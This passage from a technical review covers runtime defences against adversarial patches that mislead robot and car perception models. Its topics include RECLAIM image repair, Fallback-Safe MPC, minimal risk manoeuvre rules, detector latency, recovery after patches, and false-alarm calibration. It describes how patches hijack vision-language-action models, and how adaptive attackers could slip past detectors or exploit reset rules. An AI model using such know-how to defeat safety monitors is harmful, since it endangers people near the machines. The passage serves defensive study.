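A system can also try to remove the attack from the image and then use the image as normal. Engineers already have programs that remove haze, water drops or sensor noise. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, apply the idea to adversarial patches that mislead vision-language-action models. RECLAIM leaves the model unchanged and uses its attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the result. The method works as follows:

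1. It looks for regions that attract attention over many images, as patches tend to do. The robot's arm and gripper also attract attention, so the program calculates their position from the joint sensors and gives those areas less weight. It keeps at most five suspicious regions.
2. It tries up to nine edits on each region, such as covering it in grey, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings.
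3. It runs the model on each edited image and calculates r = (m₀ − m) / m₀, where m₀ and m are the shares of attention on the region before and after the edit. If the share falls from 40% to 8%, r is 0.8. A smaller term in the score rewards edits that make the model's next action more certain.
4. It accepts an edit only if a different kind of edit to the same region leaves the attention on the rest of the image much the same. It then uses the edit with the best score, or leaves the image alone if none qualifies.
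5. It normally keeps this choice for 20 control steps before searching again, and the new search includes edits that it used recently.

The table gives OpenVLA's success rates on 40 simulated tasks, from 80 runs without a patch and 240 runs with each kind of patch.

| Condition | Success without RECLAIM | Success with RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
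| Adversarial patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Patch that maximises errors in the robot's actions | 0% | 52.9% |
| Patch that disrupts the model's image features | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| Patch design by Lu and colleagues | 0% | 54.6% |
| Patch that disrupts the direction of movement | 8.8% | 38.3% |

The repair restores much of the lost performance, but it lowers the success rate in the three conditions without an attack. When a harmless square is in view, the repair lowers the rate by eight or nine percentage points, which is this method's equivalent of a false alarm. Most of the loss occurs on long tasks. Without a patch, success on these tasks fell from 50% to 30%, but that is only a drop from ten to six out of 20 runs. With the grey square, it fell from 32 to 17 out of 60 runs, so the effect is probably real.

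Careless editing is almost as harmful as the patch. When Zhu and colleagues covered all the suspicious regions in grey without scoring the edits, success under the first attack was only 7.1%. RECLAIM's benefit also depends on the robot model. On NORA, another vision-language-action model, it raised success under that attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

The repair also lengthened the average control step from 265 to 549 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, and each full search took about 5.9 seconds. A robot arm can hold still for that long, but the lane-keeping car would travel 146 metres. Zhu and colleagues made all the patches in advance, without adapting them to the defence. An adaptive attacker could look for a patch that misleads the model while drawing less attention, or one that makes the program erase the object the robot should pick up.

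### Keeping a recovery within reach

A sound fallback can still fail if the machine is in the wrong place when the alarm comes. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that loses its ability to detect obstacles while flying over a city. If it lands immediately, it may come down in a tree or on a busy road. The paper's controller therefore restricts normal flight so that a safe recovery is always possible.

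It builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a series of commands for the near future, sends only the first one and then plans again with new measurements. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans at each step. The normal plan uses the perception network. The fallback plan uses only measurements that stay reliable without it, such as speed from wheel sensors. The two plans must meet these conditions:

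- Rₖ ⊆ X for every step k from 0 to T. Rₖ is the set of all states the machine might be in after k steps of the fallback plan, allowing for wind and normal perception errors. X is the set of permitted states.
- R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R. The fallback plan must end in the recovery set X_R, where the machine can stay safe without the perception network. For a drone, this could be standing on open ground.
- u₀ = u₀ᶠ. The normal plan and the fallback plan must start with the same command.

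After the machine carries out the shared first command, it can still follow the rest of the fallback plan. If the alarm comes at the next step, the controller follows that plan to the recovery set.

For the lane-keeping car, the recovery set could be standing still in its own lane. Suppose the latest reliable image shows only 60 metres of road before the crest of a hill. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from a speed of at most √(2 × 3 × 60), or about 19 m/s. To keep this fallback dependable, the controller would slow the car from 25 m/s before the crest, even though the detector has raised no alarm.

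Sinha and colleagues first tested Fallback-Safe MPC on a simulated drone with an alarm that was always right. In one test, the drone's vision failed during landing. Fallback-Safe MPC broke off the landing and flew into open space, while a standard controller that assumed reliable vision crashed. In another, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed down, kept the landing area on the near side within reach, and crossed only after finding a path from which it could reach the far side. A controller that looked for an escape only after the fault came down on the road.

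The larger experiment used an imperfect detector, an autoencoder with its reconstruction error as the score. In a realistic flight simulator, an aircraft used a camera and a perception network to taxi along a runway, and had to stay within six metres of the centre line. Sinha and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, then added darkness, rain and snow to the simulation. In 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds and nothing intervened, the aircraft left the runway every time. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

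To set the threshold, the researchers recorded 100 calibration runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position. They counted an estimate as faulty if it was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or seven degrees, and noted the detector's score at the first fault in each run. They then chose a threshold that only a small share δ of those scores fell below. The resulting guarantee is

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV

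N is the number of calibration runs with a fault. TV measures how much the faults that occur in use differ from those in calibration, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. If δ is 8%, N is 49 and TV is 0, the machine stays safe with a probability of at least 90%.

With a total risk limit of 10%, the aircraft stayed on the runway in all 900 test runs. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway. At limits as low as 5%, the system almost never stopped the aircraft in a run without a perception fault.

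The test and calibration weather came from the same mix of conditions, so TV was zero by design. An attacker can create faults that look nothing like bad weather and have low scores. TV could then be close to 1, and the formula would guarantee nothing. The planning part of the method is still useful against attacks, but only if the detector raises the alarm before the perception error exceeds its limit and the attacker can't influence the measurements that the fallback uses.

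### Minimal risk manoeuvres

Road-vehicle rules call this kind of automatic stop a minimal (or minimum) risk manoeuvre. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to the United Nations treaty record (2020), the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

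If a failure prevents the system from meeting the rules, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. It keeps driving while it waits, and must strengthen its warnings within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² until the car stops.

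At 25 m/s, the car covers 250 metres in the ten seconds and another 78 metres while braking at 4.0 m/s², so it may take 328 metres and more than 16 seconds to stop. It has to steer throughout. The regulation lists the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path as an example of a failure. A gate that blocks all lane data would cause that failure, so the manufacturer needs a second source of lane information that stays available until the car has stopped.

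The manoeuvre may begin immediately after a severe failure, and the manufacturer must declare which failures count as severe. The failure of a single sensor qualifies only if something else also affects safe operation. An adversarial patch is hard to fit into this definition, because the camera is working properly and its image accurately shows a scene that contains the patch.

The car should stop where the risk is lowest, for instance on the hard shoulder. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which requires sensors to the side and rear. If the car can't reach a better place, it stops in its own lane. If the lane markings are not visible, it follows a suitable path based on the surrounding traffic and the road.

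Fully automated vehicles have no driver to ask for help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines their minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It also allows milder responses, such as a temporary speed limit or help from a remote operator, who is not allowed to drive the vehicle. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems in June 2026, requiring them to drive at least as well as a competent human.

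A vehicle can stop in an unsafe place. In April 2026, when the UN rules were still a draft, *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, pointed out a gap in their reporting duties. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a safe state when it needed to, but not one that reached that state by stopping in an unsafe location. The draft did not define "unsafe location".

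### Returning to normal operation

If the gate uses the same threshold for blocking and resuming, a score that hovers around it can make the gate alternate between the two. With a threshold of 0.5 and scores of 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.52 on four successive frames, the lane-keeping car would start braking twice in a fifth of a second. Each switch can jolt the car and confuse the drivers behind it.

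Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for returning than for leaving. The gate could block at 0.5 and resume only after the score has stayed below 0.3 for n = 40 frames in a row, or two seconds. If a share s of harmless frames scores below 0.3, and the frames are independent of each other, the average number of frames before the gate resumes is

(s⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − s)

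The wait is about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, when s is 99%, and about 136 frames, or almost seven seconds, when s is 95%. A detector that occasionally gives harmless images a high score therefore also makes each interruption longer. Successive camera frames resemble each other, so real waiting times vary more than this calculation implies.

RECLAIM provides some evidence that a response should last for a while. When Zhu and colleagues made it search again at every step, without keeping or recalling earlier edits, success under the first attack fell from 52.9% to 4.2%, and the overlap between the edited area and the actual patch fell from 51% to 17%. The experiment removed the 20-step holding period and the memory together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

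Before the machine resumes normal control, the detector's score should be low and the new lane estimate should agree with the prediction and with any other sensors, because an attacker may have found a pattern that the detector misses. The car should also be close enough to the centre of its lane for the normal controller to take over smoothly, and changing gradually from one command to the other avoids jerking the wheel. A long waiting period lets an attacker keep the machine in its fallback indefinitely by showing it a suspicious image once every two seconds.

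How soon the machine should resume also depends on whether it moves away from the source of the attack. A car passes an adversarial patch on the road within seconds, but a patch on a factory table is still there when the robot arm restarts, so someone should inspect the workspace first. A lock can accept a new attempt immediately, with a limit on repeated failures.

Existing designs and rules vary widely. Phan and colleagues' neural version of Simplex returns control to the neural network automatically, while Fallback-Safe MPC cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the system stays on after an emergency manoeuvre that avoids an imminent collision. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, it switches off, the car must not move without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. For fully automated vehicles in the EU,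 an operator can request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

The strict UN rule prevents rapid switching, but under it every false alarm that ends in a full stop leaves a car stationary on a motorway. The table compares the ways a moving machine can respond when the gate rejects an image.

| Response | Main risk | Availability | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
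| Flag | The machine follows a wrong command until someone reacts | Full | An attentive person or a planning program, and enough time to respond |
| Discard | Old information, especially in bends or when other vehicles move | Full for a fraction of a second | A trusted earlier value, motion sensors and a time limit |
| Cap the command | Slow drift continues, and a correct emergency command may be too weak | Reduced performance | Separate limits for each actuator |
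| Switch sensor or controller | The replacement may share the fault or perform worse | Partial to nearly full | An independent sensor, or a controller that works without the suspect input |
| Repair the image | The repair may miss the attack or erase something important | High on short tasks, lower on long ones, with pauses | Spare computing time and a way to judge each repair |
| Block and stop | Collision from behind, leaving the lane or stopping in a bad place | None until the system restarts | A safe place to stop and trusted information for the whole manoeuvre |
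| Block, with the recovery planned in advance | A late or missing alarm | Somewhat slower in normal operation, none after an alarm | A recovery set, a model of the machine's motion and reliable fallback measurements |

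## How quickly the gate must act

A correct rejection is useless if the fallback takes effect after the car has left its lane. Before the wheels can respond, the camera must capture and deliver the image, the detector must score it, and the system must hand control to the fallback. Some gates also wait for several rejected frames before they act.

### The delay from image to wheels

The table adds up these delays for the lane-keeping car, with a gate that acts after three rejected frames in a row.

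| Step | Time | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing and delivering the image | 120 ms | 3.0 m |
| Scoring | 40 ms | 1.0 m |
| Waiting for two more frames | 100 ms | 2.5 m |
| Switching to the fallback | 10 ms | 0.25 m |
| Response of the steering | 270 ms | 6.75 m |
| Total | 540 ms | 13.5 m |

The camera and steering figures come from *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), which describes tests of a remotely driven car. The researchers estimated the steering delay, which includes the controller's own delay, by subtracting the other delays from a measured total. The scoring time is an assumption.

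The camera and the steering account for 390 of the 540 milliseconds, so a faster detector would shorten the total only slightly. If an attack hides a stationary obstacle, and the brakes respond as slowly as the steering, the car travels those 13.5 metres before it starts to brake, then another 39 metres as it slows to a stop at 8 m/s².

Smaller machines respond faster. On the robot arm in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), the camera delays totaled about 50 milliseconds, and the arm responded about 15 milliseconds after a command. The model vehicle in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) took a median of 59.5 milliseconds from image capture to motor command, of which its neural network took only 2.5 milliseconds. But one frame in 20 took more than 118 milliseconds, and the slowest took 308. A gate's designer has to plan for those slow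 frames, because an attack can coincide with one.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its vocabulary, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018), defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) explains that the car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that time. A Texas Instruments safety manual applies the same limit to one of the company's microcontrollers, which must reach a safe state before the interval ends. The 2018 vocabulary is still in force, although ISO has marked it for revision.

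Although an adversarial patch is not a fault in this sense, a designer can treat the perception network's first wrong output as the fault and use the interval as a time budget. The end of the interval is harder to determine because, as Jones and colleagues point out, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but usually rely on judgement to decide when the situation becomes hazardous.

For a car leaving its lane, the deadline can be the moment it touches the line. In *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020) calculated the time until that moment for a prototype from the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT. In their example, the steering motor fails in a bend, the wheels return to the centre and the car goes straight on. They then subtracted the half second they assumed a car needs to settle after the steering resumes.

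| Radius of bend | Speed | Interval, calculated | Interval, simulated | Calculated time left to restore steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m | 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 1.08 s | 0.49 s |
| 230 m | 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 1.06 s | 0.41 s |
| 88 m | 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 0.24 s |

To meet the shortest limit, the prototype has a second controller on "hot standby", which runs the same calculations in parallel with the main controller so that it can take over without a jump in the steering command. The prototype detected a simulated failure and completed the switch within 10 milliseconds, and the path of a real test car did not change. A gate could switch to its fallback equally fast if the fallback is always running, but it will rarely detect an attack as quickly as this system detected an electronic failure.

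If the lane-keeping car goes straight in a 500-metre bend, it reaches the line after about 1.17 seconds. Subtracting half a second for settling leaves 0.67 seconds, which is enough for the total delay of 0.54 seconds. If the attack makes the perception network output an equally sharp bend in the opposite direction, the car reaches the line after only 0.82 seconds, which leaves 0.32 seconds after settling and is not enough.

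This comparison is conservative because it assumes that the car leaves its path as soon as the camera takes the first misleading picture. Delays in the camera and steering hold back the wrong command as well as the correction. If the perception network needs 30 milliseconds, the wrong command reaches the wheels after 420 milliseconds and the correction after 540. The wheels then follow the wrong command for only 120 milliseconds, while the car travels three metres, which is short enough in both cases.

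Engineers can also express the budget in frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. When the perception network misses the vehicle, the car's tracking program keeps tracking it, but loses it after nine misses in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. A gate that waits for three rejections would use three of those 14 frames before it began to switch.

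### Running times on embedded hardware

Researchers often time detectors on desktop computers, but cars and robots usually carry smaller computers, commonly Nvidia Jetson boards. The table gives the time per image for several defences and for the unprotected perception network on the same hardware.

| Defence and task | Hardware | Time per image | Unprotected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock, labelling photographs | Jetson Orin | 198 to 207 ms | 53 to 95 ms |
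| PatchBlock, labelling photographs | Jetson Orin Nano | 312 to 323 ms | 72 to 113 ms |
| PatchBlock, finding people | Jetson Orin | 764 to 782 ms | Not reported |
| PatchBlock, finding people | Jetson Orin Nano | 1,352 to 1,384 ms | Not reported |
| AdROD, always on | Jetson AGX Xavier | 185 ms, including the network | 15 ms |
| AdROD, on demand, during an attack | Jetson AGX Xavier | 72 ms on average, including the network | 15 ms |
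| Autoencoder detector with 5, 10 or 20 rebuilt images | Desktop graphics card | 19, 38 or 77 ms | 4 ms |

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into small squares and measures how strongly the pixel values in each square depend on those in its neighbours. It treats the most unusual squares as a possible patch and simplifies their content before the image goes to the perception network. On the Jetson Orin, this raised one classifier's accuracy under attack from 3.0% to 68.0%, compared with 79.6% on clean images.

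PatchBlock runs on the board's main processor while the perception network runs on the graphics processor. Chattopadhyay and colleagues process images in batches of two to four to keep both processors busy. Batching raises the number of images processed per second, but it adds delay in a control loop. In a batch of four, the lane-keeping car's first image would wait 150 milliseconds for the other three.

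A detector that takes about 200 milliseconds per image can check only one in four of the car's frames. Three rejections in a row would then take 600 milliseconds, and the wheels would follow the attack for about 580 milliseconds. That is just short enough if the car continues straight in the bend, but too long if it steers the opposite way.

Cai and colleagues' autoencoder detector also takes longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames when it rebuilds each image 20 times. With five or ten rebuilds it keeps up on the desktop computer, but it would probably be slower on a Jetson. Its running sum can also take several frames to raise an alarm.

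Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, found in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (2026) that attack detectors did no better than chance when they used only power consumption, temperature, memory use and processor load. The board already measures these, so using them should take little extra computation. They ran a network on a Jetson AGX Orin to mark ships in satellite images, and compared 10,000 clean images with 10,000 altered ones for each type of attack or distortion. The readings covered the whole computer, so background programs may have hidden any small effect.

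Simple image properties, such as texture and the amount of fine detail, separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly. For the one-step fast method, the detector missed 6 of 3,000 attacked images and wrongly rejected 14 of 3,000 clean ones. However, Bouhlal and Brust trained and tested each detector on the same type of attack and did not try an adaptive attack. They call their method "real-time" but give no running time for the detector, so the study does not establish that the detector would be fast enough for a gate.

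### Holding commands or checking in parallel

A gate can hold each command until the detector has finished, or send it immediately and intervene later if the detector rejects the image. Holding prevents a detected attack from moving the actuator at all, but it also delays every harmless command. With a 200-millisecond detector, each steering command would use an image that is 170 milliseconds older than necessary, and the car would receive only five commands a second. Such delays can make the car weave, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already changed.

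With parallel checking, the steering keeps its normal speed, but the first wrong commands get through. If the perception network takes 30 milliseconds, the car sends four commands before the detector has scored the first image. During those 170 milliseconds it travels 4.25 metres, and a one-degree error moves it about 7 centimetres sideways, which a lane-keeping car can tolerate. A lock should hold the command until the check finishes, since a person can wait 200 milliseconds.

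Robots that plan several movements at once fall between these cases. If one command contains eight movements and lasts 0.4 seconds, a parallel check that takes 0.2 seconds finishes after the arm has made half of them. Holding the command until the check finishes avoids this, but the arm has to pause unless the system calculates the next movements while carrying out the previous ones.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces processing time by running a simple check continuously and a slower defence only when that check raises an alarm. The check tracks each object the perception network has found and looks for sudden disappearances. If an object stays missing for three frames, the system generates up to ten altered versions of the network, each with slightly different weights and a different way of scrambling the image. A patch that hides a stop sign from the original network may not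 hide it from all of these versions.

On the Jetson, the on-demand system processes 68.7 frames a second when there is no attack, about as many as the unprotected network, and an average of 13.9 during an attack. Running all ten versions on every image reduces the rate to 5.4 frames a second. The simple check cannot detect the disappearance of a sign that the network never found.

Wu and colleagues compared the permanent and on-demand defences in a driving simulator, where a car had to stop at a sign with an adversarial patch. Neither defence missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the permanent defence still missed none, but the on-demand defence occasionally missed one and left less distance to the stop line. It started later, which used up braking distance, and the faster approach gave it fewer frames to track the sign.

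### Waiting for several rejections

If a detector has a 5% false alarm rate and its errors in different frames are independent, the probability of three false rejections in a row is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

Requiring three rejections in a row lowers the number of false alarms at 20 frames a second from 3,600 an hour to about nine. It also delays the response by two frames, during which the vehicle travels 2.5 metres, and makes detection less likely. If the detector catches 90% of adversarial frames, it has about a 73% (0.9³) chance of rejecting the first three. Requiring only two rejections out of three raises this to 97%, but raises the false alarm probability to 0.7%.

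A weak detector can take longer than the time budget allows. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught about 43% of the CIFAR-10 attacks of the type it was trained on. If frames were independent, it would need about 20 frames on average, or one second, to reject three in a row.

In AdROD, Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off by driving a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch and varying how many frames in a row the sign had to go undetected before the defence started.

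| Frames the sign must stay missing | Share of frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 7.9% |

With a limit of one frame, almost every momentary loss of an object started the slow defence. The researchers chose three.

In practice, errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because the camera sees nearly the same scene each time. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. Errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, but an error caused by an unusually reflective surface on the oncoming vehicle recurs in every frame. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes the same point about robots, which are likely to miss a dangerous area again if they have just missed it.

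Suppose each false rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The probability of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%, which is more than 300 times the figure for independent frames. The rule prevents false rejections caused by brief disturbances, such as a flash of sunlight, but prevents few of those caused by a colourful poster that stays in view for two seconds.

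Detectors also miss attacks in runs, and for a moving machine these runs matter more than the average miss rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that it sometimes failed to detect. Raising the average detection rate above about 75% did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

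An adaptive attacker can exploit a rule that resets its count after every accepted frame by getting one frame in three past the detector. This is easier for an attacker who can alter the image data than for one with a printed patch. A running sum is harder to exploit this way because one normal frame does not necessarily erase the evidence from earlier ones.

### Recovery after the patch is gone

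Discarding an adversarial image does not undo the movements it has already caused. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (September 2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues measured how much this matters for robots. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that plans movements in groups of eight, called action chunks. At 20 movements a second, one chunk lasts 0.4 seconds.

The robot worked on two sets of ten simulated tasks, LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal. The researchers digitally inserted the patch at a fixed position in the images from both robot cameras, covering about 5% of each image. When the patch was present throughout the run, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. With a random pattern of the same size, the success rates were 80% and 95%, respectively.

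To test what happens when the patch disappears, they first determined when the attack took hold by comparing the robot's planned movements with and without the patch in the same situation. They defined the onset as the start of the first two consecutive chunks in which the difference exceeded 95% of the differences caused by a random pattern. They then paused the simulation at the onset or one, two or five chunks later, removed the patch, and let the unchanged robot model continue for the remaining time.

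For a fair comparison, the robot had to resume from exactly the same situation each time. The simulator's usual save files omitted some details, including the gripper's internal command, and these omissions could change the robot's next movement. The researchers added the missing data and checked that a resumed run reproduced the original movements exactly.

A robot might also fail to recover simply because the patch covered part of the image or because its movements had been wrong for a while. *Beyond Patch Removal* separates these explanations with three controls:

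- The random-pattern control covers the same part of the image with a pattern that is not adversarial.
- The deviation-matched control has no patch. It adds errors as large as those the attack caused to the robot's movements, in a new random direction for each chunk.
- The fixed-direction control adds errors of the same size but keeps pushing in one randomly chosen direction for the whole run.

The table shows how often the robot still completed its task after the disturbance ended. Runs with no disturbance always succeeded in this comparison.

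| Task set and time of removal | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction | Deviation-matched | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, at onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| LIBERO-Long, 1 chunk later (0.4 s) | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| LIBERO-Long, 2 chunks later (0.8 s) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| LIBERO-Long, 5 chunks later (2 s) | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |
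| LIBERO-Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 1 chunk later (0.4 s) | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 2 chunks later (0.8 s) | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 5 chunks later (2 s) | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

After two seconds on LIBERO-Long, the gap between the adversarial patch and the fixed-direction control was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The size of the errors and a steady push in one direction therefore cannot explain most of the damage. The gap appeared in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The researchers could not identify why the adversarial errors are so much harder to recover from.

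The original OpenVLA, which does not plan in chunks, showed a similar effect on LIBERO-Long. Its recovery rate fell from 29.4% at onset to 3.0% after two seconds, while with the random pattern it fell from 55.9% to 42.4%. Each condition had only 33 or 34 runs.

In every failed run, the robot ran out of time with all objects still inside the workspace, so some runs might have succeeded with a higher time limit.

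The researchers also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how the robot model responds to images containing a patch. They trained it on examples from situations where the robot would succeed without the patch but fail with it. In these examples, the adapter learned to reproduce the movements the original model would make if given the same image without the patch.

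In the test, the adapter switched on one or five chunks after onset, while the patch was still visible. The patches were new, but the researchers made them with the same method as the training patches.

| Task set | No defence | Adapter on after 0.4 s | Adapter on after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 7.7% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 21.4% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Ordinary training on images with patches worked about as well, with 48.7% and 21.8% on LIBERO-Long. The delay mattered more than the choice between these training methods. Each test covered only 26 or 28 starting situations, repeated with three trained versions of the adapter. The researchers set the switching times, so the results do not include the errors of a real detector. Because the patch was digital and all the tests were simulated, the results also do not show how quickly a physical robot would become unable to recover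 from a printed patch.

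## False alarms and when acting on an alarm is worth it

Almost every input a gate checks is harmless, so false alarms largely determine how it behaves in daily use. The lane-keeping car's detector checks 20 pictures a second, or 1,200 a minute. It rejects 60 harmless pictures a minute if its false alarm rate is 5%, and 12 if it is 1%.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is adversarial, and the detector detects 90% of adversarial frames and raises false alarms on 1% of clean frames. The table shows what happens over 10 million frames, or about 139 hours of driving.

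| Frames | Total | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 99,999) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. A perfect detection rate would raise this only to 0.10%, because the harmless frames supply nearly all the alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, which is one false alarm every hour and a half. The figure of one frame in 100,000 is an assumption. On most roads attacks are probably rarer, and the share of correct alarms would then be even smaller.

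Attacked frames also come in groups. A patch that stays in view for two seconds appears in 40 frames, so a rate of one adversarial frame in 100,000 means one patch about every 56 hours. If the detector's errors were independent, a gate that waits for three rejections in a row would raise about four false alarms for each patch. If the errors cluster, so that each false rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the gate would raise about 3,200.

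### Setting the threshold on clean data

To set a threshold, a designer collects harmless images not used in training, calculates their scores and sorts them. With 1,000 images and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score. The designer needs no examples of attacks, but very low targets require many harmless images. At 0.0009%, the designer would need more than 110,000 to expect even one above the threshold.

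A detector's false-alarm rate in use can differ from its target because the new images differ from those it was tested on, as when a car tested in summer drives through snow. A thousand frames from one drive also carry much less information about the rate than a thousand frames from different drives. Some detectors compare each input with earlier inputs they accepted, so a single rejection affects later scores.

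*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this last effect in a system for maintaining machines. A neural network uses sensor data from a jet engine to estimate how many operating cycles remain before the engine fails. Engine wear does not reverse, so the monitor rejects an estimate that differs too much from the last few accepted ones. With a target of 5% and a memory of five estimates, it rejected 14.0% of the clean data from 100 test engines. In the worst-affected tenth of the engines, it rejected a third or more. A rejected estimate never enters the memory, so the monitor compares the next ones with an outdated reference and may reject them too.

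A gate that compares each detected lane with the last accepted one could fail in the same way. If it wrongly rejects a picture at the start of a bend, it keeps the straight road as its reference, which makes every later picture of the bend look more suspicious.

The remedy in *ConfGuard* is to calibrate on whole runs. The designer runs the complete monitor on m clean runs and widens the threshold until

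(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ

Here ρ is the target and Lᵢ is the highest share of run i that the monitor rejects at this threshold or any wider one. The extra 1 allows for a future run in which the monitor rejects everything. A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 runs, and 0.1% needs at least 999. With this method, the false alarm rate on the test engines fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

The guarantee covers the average run, so an individual engine or car can do much worse. It also assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on one simulated pattern of errors and tested on another, the average rate was 4.0%, but one of ten test fleets reached 6.1%. Wider thresholds also help attackers. In simulated fleets observed until the machines failed, whole-run calibration cut false alarms from 9.8% to 3.3%, but it raised the share of healthy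 readings at which an attacker could trigger unnecessary maintenance without detection from 7.6% to 12.3%.

### Testing what an alarm is worth

None of these rates shows whether the machine should act on an alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the same robot runs with different responses. The runs used two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated robot-arm tasks, and 262 of the 1,562 runs failed.

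During each run, the program saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot model every eight or ten steps. The researchers restarted the run from many of these points, 128,340 times in all. In some of the restarted runs the robot continued as before, while in others it first made a fixed recovery movement in which it paused, in some cases lowered the arm and opened the gripper, and then drew back.

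The researchers called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success from there at 50% or more. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, a set of tasks with added disturbances. Only 14 of those failures contained a recoverable point if the robot continued, and 34 did if it could also use the recovery movement. The last such point came early, at a median of step 44 out of 220 without the movement and step 64 with it. But on a version of OpenVLA-OFT weakened with noise, the movement reduced the number of failures with a recoverable point from 51 to 41 out of 87.

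The monitors in this study predict task failure rather than detect attacks. The simplest measures the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre between two checks. Others measure how jerky the movements are or how much eight sampled actions differ, or use a small network to predict failure from the model's hidden activations. An adversarial-input detector would have different error rates, but the same method can determine whether its alarms are worth acting on.

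### The break-even formula

The main calculation concerns a robot that stops when the monitor raises an alarm, resets the scene and tries again. A reset costs one unit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false alarm rate f* at which this policy costs exactly as much as ignoring every alarm:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d c (T_f − t_d)] / (Δ + C_never)

Δ = 1 + c (t_fa − T_s)

The table explains the symbols and gives the values for the simplest monitor on LIBERO-Plus.

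| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 13.72% | 11.43% |
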